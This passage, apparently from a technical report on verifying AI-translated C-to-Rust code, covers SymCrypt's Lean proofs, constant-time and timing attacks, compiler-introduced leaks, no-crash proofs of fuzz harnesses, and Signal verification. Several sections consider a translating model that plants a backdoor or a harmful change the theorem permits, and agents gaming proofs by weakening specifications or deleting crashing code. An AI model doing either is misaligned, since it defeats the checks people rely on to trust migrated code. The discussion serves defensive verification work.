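The code's owner can reduce the risk before translation starts by listing the places where the C code refuses to follow links, creates files exclusively, restricts permissions at creation, works from a directory descriptor or changes user. Each entry needs a counterpart in the Rust or a written reason for its absence. A text search finds most of these places in minutes but, like Heimdall's count of atomic instructions, doesn't show whether a protection is in the right place. It would also miss defences that depend only on the order of steps, as in `chroot`, so someone who knows the operating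 system should read the code that runs with elevated privileges.

Such a reading has to cover more than the source code. According to a reader's comment under Ubuntu's statement, the Zellic report excludes the build process from its scope. OpenNET's *Выпуск uutils 0.13, варианта GNU Coreutils на языке Rust* (November 2026) described a flaw in that process, rated 9.9 out of 10 for severity. When uutils is compiled, a script copies the tools' translated messages into a Rust file as quoted text. A message that contained the closing quotation mark could end the quotation early, and the compiler would treat the rest as program code. Reviewers concentrate on code and may skim a file of translations, so a volunteer translator could have slipped a backdoor into the finished tools. Version 0.12 fixed the flaw.

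Races also keep turning up in code written with security in mind. At the end of August, the developers of sudo-rs, the Rust version of the command that grants administrator rights, reported a race in its file-editing tool. According to unclestephen, an attacker could use it in certain configurations to redirect a file write to a different directory and possibly gain higher rights.

Canonical is now preparing to automate such rewrites. *Полмиллиона строк за десять секунд* (Antipov, 2026) describes the company's three-year project with the University of Bristol, where some of Oxidizer's developers work. Language models will translate C repositories of hundreds of thousands of lines, and the Rust will count as unverified until fuzzing and stricter equivalence checks show that it preserves the necessary behaviour. The test cases are AppArmor, which limits what programs may do, and snap-confine,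 which sets up the isolated environment in which Ubuntu runs some applications. Canonical has not committed to using the translations. The necessary behaviour of these two programs includes what happens when another process tries to get around them, so a fuzzer that runs each version alone would miss much of what Ubuntu relies on them for.

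## SymCrypt: correct results and secret-dependent timing

Attackers can sometimes work out a secret key by measuring how long a program takes to use it. A proof that the program's output is correct doesn't cover timing. For the Rust rewrite of its cryptographic library, SymCrypt, Microsoft proves that the new code computes the right results and separately tests the compiled code for leaks.

SymCrypt provides encryption, signatures and related functions for Windows, Azure Linux and Xbox, and most of it is still in C and assembly. In June 2025, Microsoft announced a rewrite in Rust to prevent memory errors and make the code easier to verify. Rust bans overlapping mutable references, which removes much of the work in proofs about C. Programs that use SymCrypt still call the same C functions.

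According to Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, preview versions of Windows already use Rust code with complete proofs for two algorithms. SHA-3 computes hashes, and ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a key in a way that should withstand quantum computers. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, give these line counts:

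| Algorithm | Status | Rust | Specification | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-3 | In preview versions of Windows | 1,741 | 140 | 10,823 |
| ML-KEM | In preview versions of Windows | 2,349 | 308 | 25,389 |
| AES-GCM (encryption) | Migration under way | 3,194 | 205 | 21,815 |
| ML-DSA (signatures) | Experimental | 3,352 | 500 | 35,006 |
| Whole project | | 16,680 | 2,827 | 124,777 |

AI agents write most of the proofs. One agent also wrote the Rust version of ML-DSA, working from the standard, SymCrypt's C code and the existing Rust for ML-KEM. Early in the project, verifying a single layer of ML-KEM took about six months. An agent now needs about a week to formalise, write and verify another algorithm, and people spend a few days reviewing the result. Ho and colleagues estimate that verification costs a few dollars per line of Rust, compared with R2C2's average of 22 cents per line of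 C.

### From Rust to a theorem in Lean

The proofs compare the Rust with the published standard for each algorithm, not with the old C code. They use Charon and Aeneas, the tools that Klaus' team applied to the Linux camera parser:

1. People and agents write the standard out in Lean, line by line where they can. They run this specification on official test values, and people review it.
2. Charon takes the Rust compiler's intermediate form of the program and converts it to a simpler format.
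3. Aeneas turns that into Lean functions without pointers. A Rust function that changes an array becomes a Lean function that returns the changed array.
4. Agents prove that these functions never panic and always return what the specification requires. Lean's kernel checks the proofs.

A simplified function from ML-KEM, which calculates with remainders modulo 3,329, shows what a theorem looks like:

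```rust
const Q: u64 = 3329;
const R: u64 = 1_290_168; // 2^32 / Q, rounded up

fn reduce(x: &mut u64) {
    let quotient = (*x * R) >> 32;
    *x = *x - quotient * Q;
}
```

The function avoids a division by multiplying by `R` and dropping the last 32 bits. For *x* = 5,000, the product is 6,450,840,000. Dropping its last 32 bits leaves a quotient of 1, so the result is 5,000 − 3,329 = 1,671. The Lean version returns either a number or a failure, because each arithmetic step could overflow. According to the theorem, if *x* is less than 2*Q*, the function succeeds and returns the remainder of *x* divided by *Q*.

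Using the standard as the reference closes the gap that undefined behaviour leaves in R2C2's theorem, because the specification requires a particular result on every input that meets the stated conditions, whatever the C code would have done. But most C programs have no published standard to compare with.

The proof work exposed an error that the port from C had introduced in SHA-3. A program can request the output of some SHA-3 functions in pieces, and a piece may start in the middle of an eight-byte word. Suppose three bytes of the current word remain and the caller asks for 11. The code should write the three bytes and then the next eight after them. The Rust version wrote the eight bytes at the start of the output buffer, which overwrote the first three and left the last three positions unset. The agent could not complete the proof for this case, so it drafted a bug report with a one-line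 fix. SymCrypt's developers found the same error independently through differential testing.

The owner still has to trust Charon, Aeneas, the Rust compiler and handwritten descriptions of some library functions and processor instructions. Ho and colleagues guard against the same kinds of cheating as R2C2's developers do. Their agents need human approval to change a specification, an axiom or the Rust code while working on a proof.

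### Two comparisons with the same answers

Another error was in Rust code for FrodoKEM, an alternative to ML-KEM. A function compares two arrays and should return FF (in hexadecimal) if they are equal and 00 if not. It collects the differing bits in a 16-bit number, `diff`, which is 0 only for equal arrays. It then subtracts 1, shifts the result right by 8 bits and keeps the last byte. If the arrays differ so much that `diff` is FFFF, subtracting 1 gives FFFE and the shift gives FF, so the function returns FF as if the arrays were equal. The shift should have been 16 bits. The error could make the program return a value that depends on a secret when it should have rejected its input.

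The theorem exposed the mistake because it specifies what the function must return. A loop that stops at the first difference would also satisfy the theorem, and is much easier to write correctly. The programmer chose the awkward arithmetic to hide how many leading elements of the arrays match, which the theorem does not cover.

These two functions show the difference on an eight-byte secret:

```rust
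fn equal_early(secret: &[u8; 8], guess: &[u8; 8]) -> bool {
    for i in 0..8 {
        if secret[i] != guess[i] { return false; }
    }
    true
}

fn equal_full(secret: &[u8; 8], guess: &[u8; 8]) -> bool {
    let mut diff = 0u8;
    for i in 0..8 {
        diff |= secret[i] ^ guess[i];
    }
    diff == 0
}
```

In `equal_full`, `^` gives 0 for equal bytes, and `|=` keeps any bit that has ever differed. With `s3cr8tpw` as the secret, the functions behave like this:

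| Guess | Answer of both | Turns in `equal_early` | Turns in `equal_full` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `aaaaaaaa` | false | 1 | 8 |
| `saaaaaaa` | false | 2 | 8 |
| `s3aaaaaa` | false | 3 | 8 |
| `s3cr8tpw` | true | 8 | 8 |

An attacker who can time `equal_early` tries all 256 values for the first byte, keeps the one that takes longest, and then repeats this for each following byte. The last byte needs no timing, because the function returns true when the guess is correct. This takes at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 different guesses, whereas searching without timing could take 2⁶⁴, about 18 quintillion.

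The attacker has to repeat each guess many times, because one loop turn takes about a nanosecond and other delays vary by far more. If a single measurement has random noise σ, the average of *n* measurements has noise of about σ/√*n*. With noise of one microsecond, the attacker needs about a million repetitions to reduce it to the length of one turn. Making that many attempts over a network is hard if the server limits them. An attacker who can run code on the same machine has better options, such as observing the processor's shared cache.

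For every secret and guess, both functions return the same answer, so their traces are identical:

Beh(`equal_early`) = Beh(`equal_full`)

`equal_full` and `equal_early` therefore refine each other. If a model translated a C version of `equal_full` into `equal_early`, the translation would pass any test suite, fuzzing campaign or symbolic comparison that compares only results, and R2C2 could prove it correct. A model might introduce this weakness unintentionally, since idiomatic Rust uses a plain `secret == guess`, which may also stop early. An attacker who planted it would not need a trigger.

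### The constant-time condition

The usual protection is a rule about what a program may do with secrets. Let *L*(*p*, *s*) be the list of all branches that a program takes and all memory addresses that it uses when it runs with public input *p* and secret *s*. The program is *constant-time* if

*L*(*p*, *s*) = *L*(*p*, *s′*) for every *p*, *s* and *s′*

For the guess `saaaaaaa`, `equal_early` continues after the first byte if the secret is `s3cr8tpw` but stops there if it is `x3cr8tpw`. The lists differ, so `equal_early` is not constant-time. For every secret, `equal_full` reads the same addresses and runs its loop eight times.

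The list includes addresses because a processor reads recently used memory faster. If a program looks up `table[secret]`, another program that shares the cache may be able to tell which part of the table the first program read. Attackers have used this to recover keys from implementations of AES, a common encryption method.

*Secure compilation of side-channel countermeasures* (Barthe, Grégoire and Laporte, 2018) points out that the name "constant-time" is somewhat misleading, because the definition never mentions time. A constant-time program may take longer for a longer message, provided the length is public. A program that meets the definition can still leak secrets, because on many processors the time a multiplication or division takes depends on the numbers involved. Processors also run instructions speculatively, before it is clear whether the program will need them, and attackers can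 exploit the traces this leaves.

Leaks can also come from outside the code that developers have protected. In *SoK*, Brumley (2026) traced one to the specification for loading private keys and confirmed it in OpenSSL and BoringSSL, two widely used libraries.

Like secrecy of outputs, the condition compares two runs of one program, so the owner can check the target without running the source. The check also reveals leaks that the translator copied from the C code. Someone has to mark which inputs are secret, because C code rarely includes that information.

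### How compilers undo the protection

The check has to look at the compiled program, because a compiler may rewrite constant-time code. Barthe, Grégoire and Laporte give this C example, in which `b` is a secret bit:

```c
int mask = -b;
x = (y & mask) | (x & ~mask);
```

If `b` is 1, `mask` is all ones and `x` becomes `y`. If `b` is 0, `mask` is zero and `x` stays the same. These lines don't branch in either case. But for some 32-bit processors, Clang 5.0 compiled them to the equivalent of `if (b) x = y`. That compilation is correct because the result is the same, but it branches on the secret.

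In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They compiled eight cryptographic libraries for six types of processor with many versions of GCC and LLVM. Of the 5,716 programs that compiled, 7.5% contained a secret-dependent branch and 6.4% a secret-dependent memory access, even though the researchers had tried to filter out leaks already present in the source. Five of the eight libraries had such leaks, including HACL\*, whose developers had formally verified that its source code has none. The most common processors were less affected than others.

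In HACL\*, the cause was a mask much like the one above. LLVM replaced it with a general "select" instruction, which it then turned into branches on some processors. Rust's compiler also uses LLVM, so careful Rust code runs the same risk. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) presents one remedy, a selection operation that LLVM must not turn into a branch. It was built for Clang first, and Rust programmers would need a way to call it.

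### Deleting the code that wipes a secret

Programs often overwrite a key with zeros when they have finished with it, so that a later memory error cannot expose it. D'Silva, Payer and Song, in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (2015), show how compilers remove this step. In simplified form, their example is:

```c
void crypt(void) {
    int key = read_key();
    /* ... work with the key ... */
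    key = 0;
}
```

Nothing reads `key` after the last line, so the assignment cannot affect any result. Such an assignment is a dead store, and compilers delete it to save time. The key then stays in memory until something else overwrites it.

Researchers have formally proved this optimisation correct, but the proofs don't cover the problem because they use the programming language's model of memory. In that model, a local variable ceases to exist when its function returns, whereas in a real computer its bytes are still there. D'Silva and colleagues describe other harmless-looking changes with similar effects. For instance, a compiler may copy a short function's body into its caller, which keeps the secret in the caller's working memory for longer.

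SymCrypt wipes secrets with `wipe_slice`, a function that uses raw pointers and external code to stop the compiler from removing the wipe. Aeneas cannot translate such code, so Ho and colleagues describe the function by an axiom that every element is 0 afterwards. This axiom helps little if a translation leaves out the call. When the wiped array is a local variable, the Lean function returns the same result with or without the call, and the theorem about that result still holds. The same would be true of a proof in R2C2.

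Deng and Namjoshi (2016) proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether removing dead stores has introduced a new leak. For programs with finitely many states, the problem is PSPACE-hard, so the time needed probably grows exponentially with program size. Checking that the removal leaves the results correct takes only polynomial time. Deng and Namjoshi therefore propose a cautious method that keeps some stores it could safely have removed.

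An owner can at least test for missing wipes by giving the program a key with a recognisable pattern, stopping it after the function returns and searching its memory for the pattern. This covers only the paths the test runs, but it also finds copies the programmer didn't know about. Rust can add such copies, because passing a value to another function may copy its bytes and leave the old ones in place.

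### Compilers with a proof

Another approach is to prove that a compiler keeps constant-time code constant-time. It would be too strict to require the same list of branches and addresses before and after compilation, since most optimisations exist to remove some of them. A better requirement is that the compiled program's list, *L*ₜ, can be calculated from the source program's list, *L*ₛ, without knowing the secret:

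*L*ₜ(*p*, *s*) = *f*(*L*ₛ(*p*, *s*))

If the source is constant-time, then *L*ₛ(*p*, *s*) = *L*ₛ(*p*, *s′*). Applying *f* to both sides gives *L*ₜ(*p*, *s*) = *L*ₜ(*p*, *s′*), so the compiled program is constant-time too. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) uses this idea for Bedrock2, a small C-like language with a verified compiler. The paper also adds a stronger definition of constant time for languages that leave some choices to the compiler.

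Barthe, Blazy and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler*, proved that a slightly modified CompCert keeps constant-time code constant-time. CompCert's existing correctness proof follows one run at a time, so it could not establish this property, which compares two runs. They changed the compilation steps that could introduce leaks, then proved that every step preserves the property. The survey *Formalization of security* (2026) finds that existing verified compilers mostly preserve constant-time code, while mainstream compilers are known to break it. It also describes an extension of Jasmin, a language for cryptographic code, whose compiler overwrites the program's working memory before a sensitive function returns.

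None of these compilers accepts Rust. Microsoft's Eurydice tool converts Rust to C for users who need C code, and the modified CompCert could compile its output, but the proof would not cover that conversion. SymCrypt's developers now plan to ship the compiled Rust directly.

### Testing the compiled program

Microsoft therefore checks SymCrypt's compiled code for leaks separately. It is extending Revizor, a fuzzer that looks for instructions that may make a processor leak private data, including through speculative execution. Ho and colleagues describe this protection as informal and limited to known leaks on x86-64 processors, although their proofs of correct results also cover ARM.

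Schneider and colleagues' method works on more types of processor. Their tool runs the compiled program in an emulator several times with different keys but the same public input and random numbers. It records every branch and memory address, and any difference between the recordings means that a branch or address depends on the key. The researchers made eight recordings per test, and the study took about a week of computing time. They found no false alarms among the many reports they checked by hand.

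A clean result has the same weakness as a clean fuzzing run, because the test would almost certainly miss a planted change that makes a signing function branch on the key for only one particular message. A tool that analyses the code itself could find the branch without guessing the message. Zhang and Barthe's *CT-LLVM* presents one designed for large libraries. The paper notes that developers seldom use the dozens of earlier tools, because those tools are hard to use and poorly maintained.

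An owner can also avoid the compiler by using assembly. Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental library that language models wrote entirely in assembly, for six instruction sets. Lean proofs establish that each algorithm matches its specification and is constant-time, and no compiler can undo the protection afterwards. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri et al., 2026) likewise proves properties of the Signal messenger's machine code. A migration to assembly would produce code that people can hardly maintain, and each type of processor would need its own version and proof.

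### What language models do with such code

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often language models preserve constant-time code or secret wiping when they translate a program. The nearest studies had models write new cryptographic code rather than translate existing code. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) examined 240 Rust samples that three models wrote for two encryption methods, and found that asking the models to reason step by step made the code worse. *CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Python and found that explicitly asking for secure code reduced some kinds of flaw but did not reliably remove them.

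Researchers could measure that rate with existing tools. They would take C functions whose compiled versions pass Schneider and colleagues' test, have a model translate them into Rust, and count how many translations fail the same test. Compiling each translation at several optimisation levels would help separate the model's errors from the compiler's, because a leak the model wrote into the source will usually show up at every level.

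## Planted bugs: what fuzzing missed and proofs caught

Researchers can measure what a check misses by planting known faults in the code and counting how many it reports. Hassnain did this for test suites, and Dasu and colleagues did it for a symbolic checker. In autumn 2026, two groups did it for machine-checked proofs. One planted new bugs in a program that a model had written, and the other reintroduced bugs that developers had fixed long before.

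### Seven bugs in a Python interpreter

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with Theorem, the company behind lf-lean. In one experiment, Claude wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of Python, and the researchers planted seven bugs in it. Random testing reportedly missed five of them, while the attempt to prove the interpreter correct exposed all seven.

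CPython, the standard Python interpreter, is written in C, so the experiment resembles a migration, although the Rust version covers only part of the language. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proof uses the Rust verifier Verus and shows that the Rust interpreter follows a formal description of CPython's behaviour. The researchers also ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs in both interpreters. The results matched in 99.95% of cases. The rest, about 850 programs, were known edge cases, but someone still has to sort through them.

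The proof shows that the Rust code matches the formal description, and the random programs test whether that description matches CPython. Once the proof is finished, any difference from CPython points to a mistake in the description or in one of the proof's assumptions, not in the Rust code.

A small invented example shows how a proof attempt can expose a bug that random programs miss. Python and Rust treat remainders of negative numbers differently: −7 % 3 is 2 in Python and −1 in Rust. A Python interpreter in Rust therefore has to correct the result. Suppose someone plants a bug in the function that does this for positive divisors:

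```rust
fn py_mod(a: i64, b: i64) -> i64 {
    let r = a % b;
    if r < 0 && b != K { r + b } else { r }
}
```

`K` is one particular large number. The function is correct for every other divisor, but for *a* = −1 and *b* = *K* it returns −1 instead of *K* − 1. A random program would expose the bug only if it computed a remainder with exactly this divisor, which is as unlikely as hitting the 64-bit trigger in the giflib calculation.

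The specification requires the result *r* to satisfy 0 ≤ *r* < *b*, and *a* − *r* to be a multiple of *b*. Verus turns the function and the requirement into formulas and uses a solver to check whether any allowed input violates the requirement. When *b* = *K*, nothing prevents *r* from being −1. The proof fails at this function, so the developer knows where to look.

A failed proof does not by itself show a bug, because verifiers also fail on correct code. A tool that rejected every program would also have caught all seven bugs. Here the proof of the interpreter itself succeeded, so the method accepts at least one correct program.

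Seven bugs is a small sample. The Clopper–Pearson interval that *CINDER* uses for test results puts random testing's miss rate between 29% and 96%, and the proof attempt's between 0% and 41%. The comparison between the two methods is more certain, because they disagreed on five bugs and the proof attempt was right each time. If the methods were equally good, the chance of that would be 1 in 32.

### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

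The same collaboration also tried to prove, for a large number of existing open-source libraries, that they never crash. The clearest account of the method comes from its critics, Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*. The libraries already take part in OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, so each has at least one fuzz harness, a short program that passes the fuzzer's bytes to the library. The researchers turned these harnesses into theorems:

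1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, a type of processor. It adds sanitizers, so that invalid memory accesses and undefined behaviour end in a crash.
2. A generator joins this program to Theorem's formal descriptions of RISC-V and of a Linux process. It then writes the theorem, and people write no part of it by hand.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and the Rocq kernel checks it.
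4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The generator writes a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude proves that one instead.

The theorem states that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally, without a memory error or failed assertion. It covers every memory layout and every response the modelled operating system may give.

In step 4, a model could make the proof easy by removing the code that might crash. The researchers discouraged this by penalising patches and giving extra credit for a proof of which inputs a patch affects. They also logged and audited all patches. Such a proof is interesting for migrations because it shows that an old program and a new one behave the same except on the listed inputs.

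The researchers obtained proofs for 239 harnesses in 123 libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. According to OpenNET, the proofs total about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 instructions needs about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. The method failed on some harnesses, and Anthropic is publishing a selection of the proofs as well as the theorems it could not prove.

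Claude found hundreds of bugs during the work, although these libraries had already been through OSS-Fuzz. One is a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Another appears only with an input of about 20 MB. Fuzzers favour short inputs because they take less time to test. A program that reads 100 MB a second could process only five 20 MB inputs a second, while Google's giflib fuzzer ran nearly 400 tests a second. A fuzzer that tried long inputs would also have to put the right bytes in them to trigger the bug.

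Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, explain a similar fault in the video library FFmpeg. A video frame in the H.264 format consists of slices, and each slice consists of small blocks of pixels. FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each block belongs to. The entries have 16 bits, and the value 65,535 means "no slice". The counter that numbers the slices has 32 bits and no upper limit. Before the decoder smooths the edge of a block, it checks whether the neighbouring block belongs to the same slice. At the edge of the picture there is no neighbour, so the entry is 65,535:

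| Frame | Number of the current slice | Entry for the missing neighbour | What the decoder does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12 | 65,535 | Leaves the neighbour alone |
| With 65,536 slices | 65,535 | 65,535 | Writes outside the picture's memory |

Ordinary video has a handful of slices per frame. The faulty marker value dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010, and fuzzers then missed it for 16 years. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found it by studying the code, without a proof. A proof attempt would also have run into it, because proving that the decoder stays within its memory requires proving that no slice ever gets the number 65,535, and a slice can get that number.

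### What the 239 theorems leave out

Each theorem covers the library only as its harness uses it. Lim and colleagues show the consequence with a small library that reads a stream of data in pieces. Its reading function should never copy more bytes than remain in the stream. By mistake, it limits the request to the length of the whole stream. Suppose the stream has 64 bytes and a program asks for 40 bytes twice:

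| Call | Starting position | Bytes left | Bytes copied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 64 | 40 | Correct |
| Second | 40 | 24 | 40 | Reads 16 bytes past the end |

The harness opens the stream, reads once and closes it. A single read starts at position 0, where the two limits are the same, so the no-crash theorem is true and the pipeline can prove it. Any program that reads twice still triggers the error. R2C2's theorems have the same limitation, because their drivers also call each function once.

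Lim and colleagues propose "verification harnesses". Each harness treats its input as a list of instructions, such as "open, read 40, read 40, close", and carries out every list that the library's rules allow. It skips forbidden steps, such as reading from a closed stream, because a crash there would be the caller's fault. A proof for all inputs therefore covers all legal ways of using the library. AI agents work out the rules from the code and documentation, and the researchers check the resulting harnesses by hand. The group has published harnesses for 29 libraries as a challenge. Proving them is harder because the library's state can change over arbitrarily many calls.

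The owner of a migrated library could use the same kind of harness to run each list of calls on both the C and Rust versions and compare the results. This would expose a difference that appears only after several calls.

The proofs are also limited to RISC-V programs, but most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors. Many libraries contain separate code for each type of processor, and a RISC-V proof does not cover the x86 version. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes an attempt to close this gap. x86 has a much more complicated instruction set, and glibc, the usual C library on Linux, does far more work before a program starts. Its version of `strcmp`, which compares two pieces of text, has 316 instructions and 45 jumps on the processor that Leip's team chose. The version in the simpler C library used by the RISC-V project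 has 14 instructions and four jumps. Leip's team has proved a security property for complete runs of a small x86 program, assuming one specific processor model, among other conditions.

The 64 MB limit is easier to deal with. The owner can reject larger inputs at run time, as with R2C2's input restrictions, or regenerate the theorem with a higher limit and repeat the proof.

### Old bugs in Signal's library

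Google DeepMind proved stronger properties for a single library. Signal is an encrypted messaging app, and its library libsignal, which is mostly in Rust, handles the encryption. DeepMind's system AlphaProof Code proves properties of the compiled program. Chaudhuri and colleagues list four guarantees:

- *Handshake secrecy*: an eavesdropper cannot learn the key that two users agree on at the start of a conversation.
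- *Authentication*: if the program accepts a message as coming from a contact, that contact really sent it.
- *Forward secrecy*: someone who steals a user's keys today cannot read earlier messages.
- *Post-compromise security*: after such a theft, the conversation becomes secret again once the two sides have exchanged fresh keys.

An agent first writes the specification in Lean under human guidance, and people approve it. The specification has to state each guarantee precisely, including what an attacker can do. Some proofs are symbolic, meaning they assume encryption is unbreakable and check for flaws in how the protocol uses it. Others are computational, meaning they allow the attacker to guess and calculate, but only for a realistic amount of time.

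A team of agents then searches for proofs without human help. A gatekeeper accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel confirms that it proves the approved specification, so an agent cannot get a proof accepted by weakening the statement.

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, though the company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives a lower figure of over three million. People have to trust about 26,000 lines, which contain the specifications and a formal description of AArch64, the instruction set of most phones. A careful reader covering 200 lines an hour would need more than three weeks of full-time work to read them. Much of the AArch64 description would also work for other programs.

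The researchers then ran the system on older versions of Signal with known vulnerabilities. According to WIRED, as quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026), AlphaProof Code identified these vulnerabilities and showed that the old versions could not pass verification. It found no new vulnerabilities in the current code it examined. The whole project took four weeks.

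The test with old versions matters because a proof of the current version could succeed for a bad reason, such as a specification so weak that any program satisfies it. If old, insecure versions fail the specification, it is at least strong enough to exclude their flaws.

Every Signal message carries a tag that only someone with the right key can calculate. Suppose, for example, that a translated version checks the tag on every message except the first in a conversation. It never crashes, and all genuine messages arrive because their tags are correct. But an attacker can send a first message with a made-up tag, and the program will accept it as coming from a contact. The authentication theorem is false for this version, so no agent can prove it.

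The proofs apply to a small program that uses libsignal for conversations between two people, not to Signal as a whole, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) lists group chats, the phone apps, key generation, and side channels as outside the scope of the proofs.

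### Proving a property or comparing with the source

Both projects prove a property of a program without comparing it to an older version. They show that Beh(target) ⊆ *G*, where *G* is the set of good traces, instead of Beh(target) ⊆ Beh(source).

The direct method has practical advantages for a migration. The prover needs no formal description of C and no way to match C data with Rust data. If the theorem is about machine code, it also covers unsafe Rust and compiler mistakes, unlike R2C2's theorem. Leip adds that machine instructions can be simpler to describe than a programming language, so there is less to trust. The direct method can also find faults that the translator copied from the source. A Rust version of FFmpeg that kept the faulty slice table would fail a no-crash proof, but a comparison with the C version would probably let it pass, since the C version has undefined behaviour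 on the same video.

The disadvantage is that somebody has to say what *G* is. This function deletes a file for a user who has the right to do so:

```rust
fn delete(user: &User, file: &File) -> Result<(), Error> {
    if !may_delete(user, file) { return Err(Error::Forbidden); }
    remove(file)
}
```

If a translator leaves out the first line of the body, the function still never crashes, and the no-crash theorem becomes slightly easier to prove because there is less code. Comparing the target with the source exposes the omission, because for any user without the right, the source returns an error while the target deletes the file.

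Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with a program's implicit rules, and notes that such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. The researchers tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. In a migration, the old program contains most of the implicit rules, which gives the owner an advantage that people looking for logic bugs usually lack.

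The next table compares three kinds of proof:

| Fault in the new program | No crash | A stated security rule | Refinement of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash on a rare input | Catches it | Catches it if the rule forbids crashes | Catches it if the source handles the input properly |
| Skipped permission check | Misses it | Catches it if the rule covers this permission | Catches it |
| Permission check missing from the source too | Misses it | Catches it if the rule covers this permission | Misses it |
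| Backdoor where the source has undefined behaviour | Misses it unless it crashes | Catches it if the rule covers it | Misses it |
| Wrong total on an invoice | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |

The owner can turn a security rule into a no-crash property by adding an assertion. For `delete`, the harness could record the user's rights beforehand and stop with an error if a file has disappeared and the user had no right to delete it. The unmodified pipeline for the 239 harnesses would then prove the rule. Many harnesses already contain assertions of this kind. A common one compresses some data, decompresses it and checks that the result matches the original, though a "compression" library that only copied its input would also pass. The assertions must be in the harness, where the translating model cannot remove them.

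Even careful specifications leave things out. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents verified the machine code of xv6, a small teaching operating system, and found 11 bugs in it. The theorems show that the kernel doesn't crash and that a few programs on it run correctly, but not that one program's data stays hidden from another. A kernel that leaked passwords between programs could therefore satisfy them.

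An owner can look for such omissions by damaging the code on purpose. Fast, a tool from Ji's 2024 thesis at the University of Waterloo, makes small changes to a verified program and checks whether the changed version still meets the specification. If it does, the specification has a gap. Fast then uses the program's tests to estimate whether the developers intended the gap. It helped confirm 13 and 21 blind spots in two open-source projects with formal verification.

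For a migrated program, the owner could delete one permission check at a time and try to prove the property again. If the proof still succeeds without a check, the theorem does not guarantee that the check is present. This takes little effort with a tool like Verus, which searches for the proof automatically. It takes much more work for machine code, where any edit moves instructions to new addresses and breaks the old proof. An agent would have to write a new proof before anybody could tell whether the property still holds.

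A proof can also miss a planted bug if it is about a simplified model of the program. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how an Anthropic developer had Claude formalise one of the company's programs in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus welcome this as a way to find bugs, but point out that such a proof verifies only its own model and specification. If the same language model translates a program and then writes the formal version, a planted change can be in one and not the other. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a way to avoid this for part of a blockchain system. The company first proved a property of a model of the code, which exposed a design error before anyone wrote the real program. It later proved that the real C++ function is equivalent to the model.

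*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) checks security software that AI agents write in Ada/SPARK, first with proofs, then with official test values, message exchanges with independent programs such as OpenSSL, and tests for secret-dependent timing. The paper concludes that no single check suffices. In a migration, the old program could take the place of the independent programs.

### How planted bugs differ from hidden ones

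Neither experiment tested a model that was trying to hide a change. How far the results apply to such a model depends on the method.

Random testing's miss rate of five in seven applies only to the triggers these researchers chose. Someone trying to avoid detection would choose rarer triggers, so the miss rate for deliberate changes is probably higher.

For a proof, neither the rarity of the trigger nor the disguise matters, only whether the change violates the theorem. A skilled adversary therefore gains little by hiding a forbidden change better, but a lot by finding a harmful change that the theorem permits. (Errors in the checker or in its description of the machine are another matter.)

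This also limits what the seven bugs show about the 239 no-crash proofs. The interpreter's specification defines in detail what each Python program should do, so almost any change to the interpreter's results violates a theorem. The no-crash theorems are much weaker. If the researchers had planted seven skipped permission checks in the 123 libraries, those proofs might well have missed all of them.

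The old Signal bugs have the advantage that nobody invented them for the test, but somebody did find them, and undiscovered bugs may be of a different kind. A model may also have read about the old bugs in training. Carlini and colleagues test their models on unknown bugs partly because it is hard to tell whether a model has discovered a known bug or remembered it. Memory can't make a false theorem provable, so it doesn't undermine the result that the old versions failed, but it may have helped the agents name the cause. The people who wrote the specification may also have known about the old bugs and written it to cover them.

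Testers sometimes use planted bugs to estimate how many real ones remain. If a test finds 2 of 7 planted bugs and 10 real ones, they assume that it found the same share of both:

10 × 7/2 = 35 real bugs in total, of which 25 remain

Category Labs uses a related method, mark and recapture, which biologists developed to count animals. Both methods assume that the remaining bugs are about as easy to find as the others. Deliberately hidden bugs break this assumption, so a low estimate of remaining bugs is no evidence that none were deliberately hidden.

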